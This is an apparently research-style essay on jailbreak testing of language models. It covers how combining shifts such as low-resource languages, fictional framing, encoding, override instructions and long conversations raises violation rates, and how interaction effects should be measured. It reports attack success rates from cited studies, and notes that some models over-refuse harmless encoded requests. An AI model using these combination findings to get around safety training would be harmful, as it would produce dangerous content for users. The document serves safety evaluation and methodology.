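# Interaction effects when safety shifts are combined in language model testing

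## Refusals, shifts and testing one change at a time

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or running a fraud. Researchers then test how well the training holds by making the same harmful request in another language, inside a story, in code, or late in a long conversation. Most tests make only one of these changes at a time. When two are combined, the model may give harmful answers more or less often than the separate results suggest, and readers can't tell which from those results alone.

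### How a model learns to refuse

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast corpus, much of it from the internet, and picks up many things nobody chose to teach it. In alignment, developers then adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is usually a refusal.

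The training data for refusals can be simple. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used two harmless requests for every harmful one and gave each harmful request a target answer drawn at random from a list of twenty stock refusals. Large developers use more elaborate methods. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. A reasoning model receives a request together with the written safety policy, works through the policy and answers. The developers then train the model on that reasoning and answer with the policy text removed from the request, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. They also use reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying or refusing correctly.

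Training of this kind ties refusal to a request's apparent intent, which can change with wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same information about setting off pyrotechnics in two ways. The model refused the version that sounded like a plea for instructions and fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to multiply a score for the answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero even if the question looked innocent. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a further step, training against an automated attacker in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations.

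No collection of safety examples can cover everything in the pretraining corpus. Peláez-González and colleagues trace the problem to the uncovered areas, where the model has learned to respond but has seen few or no refusals. For example, a model may handle a language well but have seen almost no safety examples in it. This is the usual concern about *low-resource languages*, which have little text in the training data and tend to get less safety training too.

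This concern applies to some models much more than others. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised cyberattack requests in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also runs classifiers and offline detection alongside the trained refusals, so a test of a finished product may measure those safeguards as well as the model. Many of the studies that combine shifts used models from 2023 to 2025, so their percentages may not apply to newer models.

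### The axes

A *shift axis* is one way a test prompt can differ from the plain request. Suppose the plain request is a harmless one, in English, for instructions on baking bread. On the language axis, the tester might ask in isiZulu instead. The framing axis covers role-play, persuasion and other changes of setting, such as asking the model to play a village baker teaching an apprentice. The encoding axis changes the characters but keeps the message, as when the tester sends the request in Morse code. The length axis is the length of the conversation or context, so the bread question might come after twenty exchanges about kitchen equipment or at the end of a hundred pages of recipes. A *single shift* changes the request on one axis, such as asking in isiZulu, while a *combined shift* changes it on more than one, such as asking the village baker in isiZulu.

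Researchers define these categories for convenience, and a test that seems to apply one shift may apply two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the usual encoding test both alters the characters and adds instructions saying that the text is encoded. They also tested the same instructions with readable text. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instructions caused most of the effect that testers had attributed to encoding. The model refused 10% of harmless requests in plain form and 83% when only the instructions were added. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instructions alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 12%, and changing the characters as well raised them to 33%.

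### How a test is scored

The tester takes a list of harmful requests, applies the shift to each and collects the answers. A *judge*, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer is a violation. The *violation rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer; papers often call it the attack success rate. The *refusal rate* is the share the model declines. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also misread the request, go off topic or produce nonsense.

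That remainder matters a good deal when the shift makes a request harder to read. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent single requests in English and four African languages to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and sorted the answers by hand into harmful, safe and unrelated. Language clearly affected the mix of the three labels (p < 0.001), but its effect on harmful answers was no longer significant once they merged the safe and unrelated answers (p = 0.089). This is weak evidence that language has no effect on harm, since only 47 requests passed their check on translation quality and English had the lowest violation rate on every model. It does show that unrelated answers can account for much of a language effect.

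Poor writing can hide a violation in the same way. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested models including Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and found that persuasive requests in Punjabi about illegal activity had an average violation rate of 69%. The rate rose to 82% when replies had to be in English, so some of the apparent safety in Punjabi probably came from poor writing in that language.

A high refusal rate can mislead as well. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 99% of harmful requests in one encoding, but it also refused 99% of harmless requests in the same encoding. In plain text, it had refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. The model had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of request, and testers can detect this only by including harmless requests as a control. OpenAI already reports both the safe handling of unsafe requests and the unnecessary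 refusal of harmless ones for GPT-6 Astra.

The judge also makes errors. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models with spoken requests that mix languages, used a GPT-4.1 judge with three labels (refused, jailbroken, deflected) and compared its verdicts with those of two people. Across 360 comparisons, judge and human disagreed only twice over whether an answer was a refusal or harmful, but 39 times over whether it was harmful or merely off topic. Judges with only two labels can do far worse. One that Zhang and colleagues tried reported a successful attack in 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless requests. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) guards against some of these errors by counting a violation only if the answer is unsafe and also serves the original request.

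Comparisons between conditions also require *matched prompts*, the same underlying requests in every condition. Otherwise a difference in rates may come from a difference in the requests. Even matched prompts can differ in harmfulness, because a transformation can remove the harm. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), 134 of 150 altered prompts kept the harmful intent of the original. Answering one of the other 16 may not be a safety failure.

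### One axis at a time

A *one-axis-at-a-time design* compares the plain request with each shift on its own, while a *crossed design* tests every combination of the chosen levels. Suppose a tester has four axes, each with a plain version and four shifted versions. Testing one axis at a time takes 17 conditions, while crossing them all takes 625. At 100 requests per condition, the tester would have to judge 1,700 answers for the first design and 62,500 for the second.

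The results are also easy to interpret, because if only the language changed, any change in the violation rate came from the language. Published safety evaluations often follow this layout. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ranks seven frontier models separately on adversarial and multilingual tests. Anthropic's September 2026 account of Claude Mythos 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. The model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests. Such figures can be sound for the conditions they describe, but they don't show the effect of a persuasive framing in a low-resource language.

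To predict a combined shift from single ones, a tester has to assume that each shift raises the violation rate by the same amount whether or not the other is present, so that the two rises can be added. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interaction, and *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates it with corn. An ordinary variety yields 10 units with little fertiliser and 12 with a lot, while a better variety yields 14 with little. If the extra fertiliser adds 2 units to any variety, the better variety should yield 16 with a lot. In the example it yields 18, which an experimenter could learn only by planting that combination.

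The statistician George Box (1989) illustrates the problem with rabbits in *Do Interactions Matter?*. A doe alone in a hutch produces no young, and neither does a buck alone, so someone testing one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Box also describes a ball bearing whose life increased fivefold when engineers raised two factors together, a gain that decades of manufacture had missed. These examples show that interactions can be large, but not whether they occur in language models or in which direction.

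Testing one shift at a time saves less than it seems to when there are only a few shifts. With two shifts and 300 answers, it puts 100 answers in each of three conditions and compares 100 shifted answers with 100 plain ones for each shift. A crossed test puts 75 answers in each of four conditions, including one with both shifts. Half of its answers carry any given shift, so it can estimate that shift's average effect by comparing 150 answers with the shift to 150 without it.

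### Combinations in *Jailbroken*, and the four cells

Much of the vocabulary for failed refusals comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which describes two causes. Under *competing objectives*, safety training conflicts with the training to follow instructions and continue a text plausibly, and a framing can exploit that conflict. Under *mismatched generalization*, the model can process an input, such as encoded text, that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. Combinations were among the strongest methods, with top violation rates of 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3, both now long superseded. A combination can be strong without exceeding the sum of its parts' separate effects. The simplest one joined two framing instructions to an encoding. On GPT-4, adding the increase from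 each of the three parts to the rate for unmodified requests predicts violations on 24 of the 32 requests, but the combination produced 18. On Claude v1.3, the same sum predicts 17, but the combination produced 21. With so few requests the gaps are only suggestive, but they go in opposite directions on the two models.

Later measurements are just as divided. Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs of prompt transformations did no better than the stronger transformation alone on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek models. But in a small test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Shida, Imai and Kansa (*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, 2026) reported that individually weak framings became much stronger together.

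The smallest test that can settle the matter for one pair of shifts has four cells: neither shift, each shift alone, and both. Wei and colleagues' results contain a ready example. One shift encodes the request, and the other asks for the answer in the same encoding. Both lie on the encoding axis, but the layout is the same for a language and a framing. These are the violations on GPT-4, out of 32 matched requests:

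| | Ordinary answer | Encoded answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary request** | Neither shift: 1 (3%) | Second shift alone: 2 (6%) |
| **Encoded request** | First shift alone: 3 (9%) | Both shifts: 11 (34%) |

Testing one shift at a time fills every cell except the bottom-right one, where both shifts are combined. A tester who assumed that the increases add would expect 4 violations there based on the other three cells, but Wei and colleagues counted 11. The gap was larger for Claude v1.3, which had 0 violations with neither shift, 0 with the encoded request alone, 1 with the encoded answer alone and 12 with both. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, had 1 violation with both shifts, the same as with neither. But it gave unclear answers to 29 of the 32 requests in the combined cell, mostly because it could not read them, so its low count is not evidence that its refusals held.

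## What it means for two shifts to do more than their sum

A tester can boil a four-cell table down to one number. Write p00 for the violation rate with neither shift, p10 for the rate with the first shift alone, p01 for the rate with the second alone, and p11 for the rate with both. The *interaction contrast* is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

If the interaction is positive, the combined shift is *superadditive*, meaning that it raises the violation rate by more than the sum of the two separate rises. If the interaction is negative, the combined shift is *subadditive*, and if it is zero, the rises add. In Wei and colleagues' GPT-4 counts, the interaction is 11 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 7 of 32 requests, or 22 percentage points. In their Claude v1.3 counts, it is 12 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 11 requests, or 34 points.

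The last term, p00, is added because both single-shift rates include the violations that occur with no shift at all, so subtracting both rates removes those violations twice. The same number can be written (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00), which is the rise the first shift causes when the second is present, minus the rise it causes alone. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call it the standard interaction contrast. They work in epidemiology, where a typical question is whether smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects. Pharmacologists speak of *synergy* and *antagonism*, as Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif (2017) explain in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*. Papers on language models have borrowed "synergy", though not always with the same meaning.

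*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, a model since superseded, gave unsafe answers to harmful requests in ten languages, with and without published attack prompts. Plain requests had a violation rate of 4% in English and 8% in Bengali, while one attack reached 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. Translation into Bengali therefore added 4 points to the rate for plain requests and 67 points to the rate for the attack, a contrast of 67 − 4 = 63 points. A second attack, which relied on logic, reached 61% in English and 63% in Bengali, so its contrast was 2 − 4 = −2 points.

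### Refusal rates reverse the sign

Many studies report refusal rates instead of violation rates. If every answer is either a refusal or a violation, each refusal rate is one minus the violation rate, and the contrast becomes

(1 − p11) − (1 − p10) − (1 − p01) + (1 − p00) = −(p11 − p10 − p01 + p00)

When measured in refusal rates, the 63 points for Bengali become −63. A negative interaction in a table of refusal rates therefore means that the shifts reinforce each other, and anyone comparing it with a table of violation rates has to flip the signs in one table first.

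The contrasts in violation rate and refusal rate are no longer equal and opposite when some answers are neither refusals nor violations. Suppose the violation rates in the four cells are 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%, which gives a contrast of zero, but the combined shift garbles the text so badly that the model goes off topic on another 40% of requests. The refusal rates are then 95%, 90%, 90% and 45%, which gives a contrast of −40 points. This could be mistaken for strong reinforcement, even though the combined shift adds no more violations than the two shifts add separately.

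The gap can be very large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Low-resource-language attacks had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, which typically looks for stock refusal phrases. When a Qwen3 model scored the harm in the answers, the rate was 2.7%.

### Rival baselines

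A contrast of zero is only one definition of "no interaction". To call a combination surprising, a tester needs a *baseline*, which is a rule that predicts p11 from the other three cells. There are several reasonable rules to choose from.

The interaction contrast uses the simplest baseline, that effects add in percentage points: p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. This would hold exactly if each shift produced violations on a separate set of requests and no request needed both shifts to produce a violation.

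In practice the sets may well overlap. If each shift has its own independent chance of causing a violation on any request, both will sometimes succeed on the same request, and adding counts that request twice. The model then avoids a violation only if neither shift causes one, so the refusal rates multiply (treating every answer that isn't a violation as a refusal):

1 − p11 = (1 − p10) × (1 − p01) / (1 − p00)

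Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence. Roell and colleagues recount that Bliss's own example was an organism exposed to two compounds that might attack different vital systems. When violation rates are low, the rule gives almost the same answer as adding. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* contains the algebra that explains why. Under the rule, the interaction contrast equals p11 × p00 − p10 × p01, which is close to zero when the rates are low.

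Safeguards in series lead to a very different prediction. In an invented example, a system has two independent filters that each catch 95% of harmful requests. A request gets a harmful answer only if both filters miss it, which happens 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. One shift, such as translation, cuts the first filter's catch rate to 10%, and another, such as encoding, does the same to the second filter. With either shift alone, one filter misses 90% of requests and the other misses 5%, so the violation rate is 4.5%. With both shifts, it is 90% × 90% = 81%.

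Adding the effects would predict 8.75%, so this combination is superadditive by about 72 points. But multiplying the violation rates predicts it exactly:

p11 = p10 × p01 / p00 = 4.5% × 4.5% / 0.25% = 81%

Neither shift alters what the other one does. The translation cuts the first filter's catch rate from 95% to 10% whether or not the text is encoded, and the filters don't influence each other. Independent mechanisms can still produce a large interaction in percentage points, because as long as one filter works, it catches most of what the other misses. A tester who tried one shift at a time would never see a violation rate above 4.5%.

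*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a medical example. A disease develops only if two independent stages both occur, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The combined effect is superadditive and exactly multiplicative, although the exposures do not interact biologically.

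Researchers often adopt another rule by default when they fit a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The *odds* of a violation are p / (1 − p), so a rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Logistic regression adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as multiplying effects on the odds: odds11 = odds10 × odds01 / odds00. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% examined an interaction but only one reported it in additive terms. They suspect the reason is convenience, since standard software prints the logistic version automatically.

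Bugnot and colleagues, who study pairs of prompt transformations, use a weaker criterion. They call a pair synergistic if its violation rate is higher than that of either transformation alone, or p11 > max(p10, p01). GPT-4o's 63% in Bengali with the logic-based attack meets this criterion because the higher single-shift rate was 61%, but the pair is subadditive by 2 points. If both shifts raise the violation rate, every superadditive pair meets the criterion, as do many pairs that aren't superadditive. A superadditive pair can fail it if one shift lowers the rate, for instance by making the request hard to read. With rates of 20% for the plain request, 5% and 30% for the single shifts, and 25% for both, the contrast is +10 points, but the combined rate is lower than the second shift's rate alone.

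The rules can give very different predictions for the same three cells:

| Baseline | Two filters | GPT-4o, Bengali and first attack | GPT-4o, Bengali and logic-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates multiply | 8.6% | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Effects add in percentage points | 8.75% | 19% | 65% |
| Effects add in log-odds | 47% | 27% | 77% |
| Violation rates multiply | 81% | 30% | 122% |
| Better single shift | 4.5% | 15% | 61% |
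| **Actual rate with both shifts** | **81%** | **82%** | **63%** |

When both shifts raise the violation rate, multiplying refusal rates always gives the lowest of the first four predictions, and multiplying violation rates gives the highest. A combined rate above the highest prediction is reinforcement under any of these rules. GPT-4o's 82% is far above 30%, so it counts as reinforcement whichever baseline is used. The 63% is just above the prediction from refusal rates, slightly below the sum and well below the log-odds figure, so a researcher could describe it as reinforcement, near-independence or cancellation, depending on the rule.

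VanderWeele and Knol show the same split with real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding predicts 1.5% and multiplying predicts 5.8%, so the actual risk with both is higher than the additive prediction and lower than the multiplicative one. The multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by (p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) / p00, which is zero only if one of the two factors has no effect. Two shifts that both have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two axes interact, or that they are independent, means very little until the researcher names a scale.

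### Ceilings and floors

A violation rate cannot go above 100% or below 0%, which limits the contrasts a test can produce. Suppose a model refuses every plain request and each of two shifts lowers the refusal rate by 60 points. Adding the two effects predicts a violation rate of 120%, which is impossible. Even if the combined shift produced a violation rate of 100%, the contrast would be 100 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −20 points, so the result must be subadditive however the shifts work. Roell and colleagues use the same numbers in an example of two drugs that each kill 60% of cells. Multiplying refusal rates avoids the impossible prediction, because 40% × 40% leaves 16% refused and a violation rate of 84%. Multiplying violation rates can still predict a rate above 100%, as the 122% in the table shows.

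The combined violation rate can't exceed 100%, so a combination can be superadditive only if p10 + p01 − p00 is below 100%. Tests of strong shifts will therefore tend to find cancellation. If both single shifts leave the violation rate near zero, the combined rate has almost no room to fall below that sum, so any sizeable interaction must be reinforcement.

The contrast also depends on the starting rate. Suppose two shifts each multiply the odds of a violation by 20 on every model, so they never interact in log-odds. On a model with a 1% violation rate for plain requests, each shift alone gives 16.8% and the two together give 80.2%, a contrast of +48 points. On a model that starts at 30%, each shift alone gives 89.6% and the two together give 99.4%, a contrast of −50 points. Two studies could therefore report opposite signs for the same pair of shifts just because one tested a safer model.

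The effective ceiling may also be below 100%. A model can't give a harmful answer to a request that it can't read or lacks the knowledge to fulfil. If 30% of requests are of this kind, the violation rate can't exceed 70%, and the tester may mistake this ceiling for a sign that the two shifts cancel each other.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models were tested. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because recall is an indirect measure of something hidden, such as the quality of the stored information, and equal changes in quality may not produce equal changes in recall.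 Loftus drew four possible curves from information quality to the probability of recall, all of which rose throughout. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so there is no interaction in speed, but there is one in travel time.

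An interaction is *removable* if some rescaling that keeps the values in the same order makes the effects add. Even the 63-point contrast for GPT-4o is removable. If its four rates of 4%, 8%, 15% and 82% are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the contrast becomes 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. These scores are arbitrary, and none of the usual scales comes close to them. Still, if a researcher knows only that the violation rate rises as some hidden strength of refusal falls, the researcher cannot conclude from the four rates that the two shifts interact in their effect on that hidden strength. Loftus points out that assuming an S-shaped curve, as logistic regression does, doesn't help unless the researcher knows exactly which S-shaped curve it is.

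No rescaling that preserves order can remove a *crossover* interaction, in which one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect. The ten-language results for GPT-4o seem to include one. With the logic-based attack, the violation rate was higher in Arabic (65%) than in Telugu (54.5%), but with the other attack it was lower in Arabic (17%) than in Telugu (38.5%). However, this pair was chosen because it shows the largest such reversal among the ten languages, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

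In a borderline case, one shift appears to do nothing unless the other is present. On Claude v1.3, encoding the request left violations at zero when the answer was ordinary but raised them sharply when the answer was encoded too. If the encoded request really has no effect on its own, no rescaling can remove the interaction, because two equal rates stay equal on any scale. But zero violations in 32 requests is compatible with a true rate of several per cent, so the two rates may well differ. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against inferring equal rates from such a result, since a test has little power to detect small differences near a floor or a ceiling.

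Few researchers seem to distinguish removable from nonremovable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and judged only 4 nonremovable. Of 100 people they surveyed, mostly psychology students and professors, only 4 recognised a removable interaction as removable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning beyond interactions. A four-cell design yields three effects, the average effect of each factor and their interaction, and they argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable.

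### Rates of 0% and 100%

Well-defended models often produce no violations in the plain condition, which leaves some of the baselines undefined. A rate of 0% has odds of zero, and zero has no logarithm. Calculating the odds for a rate of 100% requires dividing by zero. On the Claude v1.3 counts, the log-odds interaction comes out as zero divided by zero.

The usual correction adds a small constant, commonly 0.5, to the counts of violations and non-violations in every condition. For Claude v1.3, adding 0.5 makes the odds under both shifts about 13 times what the rule predicts, and adding 0.1 makes them about 17 times. The interaction has the same direction in both cases, but its size depends partly on the constant the tester chose.

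Multiplying violation rates has a similar weakness, because the formula divides by p00. In the two-filter system the true p00 is 0.25%, so a tester with 100 plain requests would see no violations about 78% of the time and could not make a prediction. If the tester measured 0.5%, the predicted combined rate would fall from 81% to 40.5%. The true rate of 81% would then look like strong reinforcement, even though multiplication fits this system perfectly. Adding in percentage points avoids this problem, because an error of a quarter of a point in p00 shifts the prediction by only a quarter of a point.

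### Matching the scale to the question

For questions about expected harm, percentage points are the natural unit. VanderWeele and Knol argue this with the example of a scarce drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The cure rate rises by a factor of 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the STROBE guideline for reporting epidemiological studies, which describes a consensus that absolute risks suit public-health and clinical decisions better than relative risks.

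The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o. Bringing the Bengali violation rates down to the English ones would prevent 40 violations per 1,000 plain requests and 670 per 1,000 requests with the first attack. It doesn't matter here that the interaction is removable, because a developer cares about the harmful answers themselves, not a hidden quantity behind them. The developer would still need to know how common each kind of request is. Someone trying to get a harmful answer will look for the cell with the highest rate, so the relevant test in that case is whether the combination beats the better single shift.

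Claims about causes need a baseline that follows from the proposed mechanism. If a researcher believes that a translation and an encoding defeat separate filters in series, the violation rates should multiply, and a 72-point contrast is no evidence against that belief. If the researcher believes instead that either shift can cause a failure by itself, the refusal rates should multiply. Pharmacologists choose between baselines in a similar way. According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Bliss independence was meant for drugs that act on different targets. Loewe additivity, a separate rule for drugs with the same target, treats the second drug as a further dose of the first.

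The distinction matters for shifts that come in degrees, such as conversation length. Suppose 50 turns of small talk raise the violation rate from 0% to 2%, and 100 turns raise it to 30%. If a tester treated the two halves as separate shifts, adding their effects would predict 4%, and the 30% would look strongly superadditive, although the second half is only more of the first. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* found the same kind of error in simulations. Pairs that did not interact by Loewe's definition looked antagonistic under Bliss independence when dose-response curves were shallow, and synergistic when they were steep. Two role-play framings that exploit the same weakness could mislead a tester in this way.

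A good fit to a baseline does not prove the mechanism behind it. VanderWeele and Knol note that a multiplicative pattern can come from two independent stages or from a single stage in which the causes interact. Comparing the four cells can sometimes show that certain requests need both shifts to draw a violation. On GPT-4, 11 of the 32 matched requests drew violations when both shifts were combined, and at most 6 of those (3 + 2 + 1) can also have done so in the other three cells. At least 5 requests therefore failed only in the combined condition. Paired outcomes would give the exact number.

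Since different questions need different scales, VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures and, where possible, the risk in each of the four cells. For language models, the number of requests and the share of answers that were neither refusals nor violations belong in the same table. Readers can then calculate any baseline, which they cannot do from a single coefficient or the word "synergistic".

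## Every ordered pair of twelve prompt transformations

A four-cell table covers one pair of shifts, and the pair a researcher picks may be unusual. Bugnot and colleagues took twelve ways of rewriting a harmful request and tested every pair in both orders, for a total of 132 ordered pairs. They applied each pair to 520 requests from AdvBench, a public list of short harmful requests in English, and sent the rewritten requests to deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

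Bugnot and colleagues picked these models because all three block direct requests but still let some weak transformations through. With a model that refused everything, they would have had nothing to compare. All three models are now out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT models. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the name deepseek-chat referred to a succession of models, from V2 to V4-Flash, so the name alone doesn't identify the version they tested.

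### The transformations on their own

A language model did the rewriting, with separate instructions for each transformation. These are the violation rates when Bugnot and colleagues applied one transformation at a time to all 520 requests:

| Transformation | deepseek-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Faulty justification | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
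| False premises | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Worked examples | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence completion | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Claimed privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Override instruction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Obfuscation | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
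| **Average** | **11.9%** | **14.8%** | **7.0%** |

Fictional framing, which puts the request inside a story, is far stronger than any other transformation in the table. Without it, the averages fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Translation and encryption worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the other two models.

This is a fair test for reinforcement because the rates are low enough that nearly every pair could far exceed the sum of its two individual rates. The largest sum, for fictional framing and translation on GPT-3.5 Turbo, is 94.3%, so the 100% ceiling didn't force any pair to be subadditive, although the ceiling in practice may be lower.

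The twelve transformations are unevenly spread over the axes. Translation changes the language, and encryption and obfuscation change the characters. The other nine are framings, if paraphrase and worked examples count as framings. On that count, 72 of the 132 ordered pairs combine two framings, so a claim about "most pairs" is largely about changes along a single axis.

### Two criteria for a successful pair

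To build a pair, the rewriting model applied one transformation to the request and then applied the other to the result. Bugnot and colleagues counted the pair as successful on a given model only if both transformations were still recognisable in the final prompt (*completeness*) and the pair beat the better of the two transformations used alone (*validity*).

The completeness criterion guards against losing one transformation while adding another. If the rewriting model translates a request but returns to English when it adds a story, the final prompt's violation rate doesn't measure the effect of combining the two transformations. Bugnot and colleagues checked for this with a set of classifiers, each working only from instructions to detect one transformation.

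Each classifier is a language model, and on 266 prompts the researchers labelled by hand, the classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on average. Checking a pair of transformations requires two classifications. If their errors are independent, both are correct for about 84% of prompts, so some of the "complete" prompts probably contain only one transformation.

Some pairs survived in very few prompts, which makes their violation rates unreliable. For each model, Bugnot and colleagues therefore dropped every pair whose number of surviving prompts was below the median (134 out of 520 on deepseek-chat). They then scored the remaining pairs, roughly half of the 132, for validity.

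### Few pairs beat their better part

Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the 132 ordered pairs, or about 7 to 18 pairs, met both criteria. Bugnot and colleagues scored half of the pairs for validity, and roughly 10% to 28% of those met both criteria.

Even that is low for a validity criterion that accepts any margin, however small. Suppose a pair and the better of its two transformations both have a true violation rate of 10%. With 134 surviving prompts for the pair and 520 for the single transformation, the measured rates could easily differ by 5 points by chance, and the pair would come out ahead about half the time. If most of the scored pairs were as good as their better transformation, around half of them should have passed. So few did that most were probably worse. Some of the pairs that passed may also have done so by chance.

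No pair beat both of its parts on all three models. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that successful combinations depend on the model's safety training, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If 14% of pairs passed on each model purely at random, about 0.4 pairs (132 × 0.14³) would be expected to pass on all three. Finding none rules out a large group of pairs that work everywhere, but it can't distinguish model-specific weaknesses from noise.

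Two of the models share a clearer pattern. Adding worked examples after false premises, faulty justification or translation succeeded on both deepseek-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo. This overlap seems less likely to be chance because all three pairs end with the same transformation. Worked examples alone were also much weaker on GPT-4 Turbo.

### Transformations that disappear

Many pairs failed because the second transformation erased the first. Obfuscation, which scatters symbols through the text, was the worst case. When it came first, most pairs had no surviving prompts. Encryption followed by paraphrase also tended to lose one of the two changes. The rewriting model may have cleaned up the odd characters. Changes of meaning survived more often. False premises remained alongside the other transformation in an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts.

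Bugnot and colleagues treat these failures as informative about safety training. But a transformation that disappears during rewriting is lost before the tested model answers, so the loss can't show how that model refuses, only that this way of building the pair doesn't work. Writing the story first and then encoding the finished text with a program would keep both changes.

Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, combined transformations similarly. Programs applied 20 reversible text transformations in random sequences, with ordering rules so that, for example, binary encoding came only after changes to whole words. Huang suggested that a random composition may be about as effective on average as a single transformation. The evidence is indirect because Huang tried 25 random compositions on each of 320 harmful requests and counted a success if any of them drew a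 harmful answer. This worked on 84% to 91% of requests across three Claude 3 and 3.5 models and two GPT-4o models, comparable to trying all 20 single transformations.

A success rate over many attempts depends on both how strong each attempt is and how varied the attempts are. Twenty-five weak compositions that fail on different requests can match twenty stronger transformations that fail on the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of responses an attack may collect can reverse the ranking of attacks. Huang's result therefore doesn't show that a typical composition equals a typical single transformation on one attempt. If the two were equal, the typical composition would be subadditive, since it would add nothing to what one of its parts achieves alone.

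### Order, and the case of fictional framing

Some pairs kept both changes in the prompt but were still ineffective. Pairs that combined an override instruction with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrase kept both changes in 338 prompts on average, but their average violation rate was only 0.76%. Used alone, those four transformations averaged 5.1% across the three models. An instruction to ignore earlier rules may make a disguised request easier to recognise as an attack.

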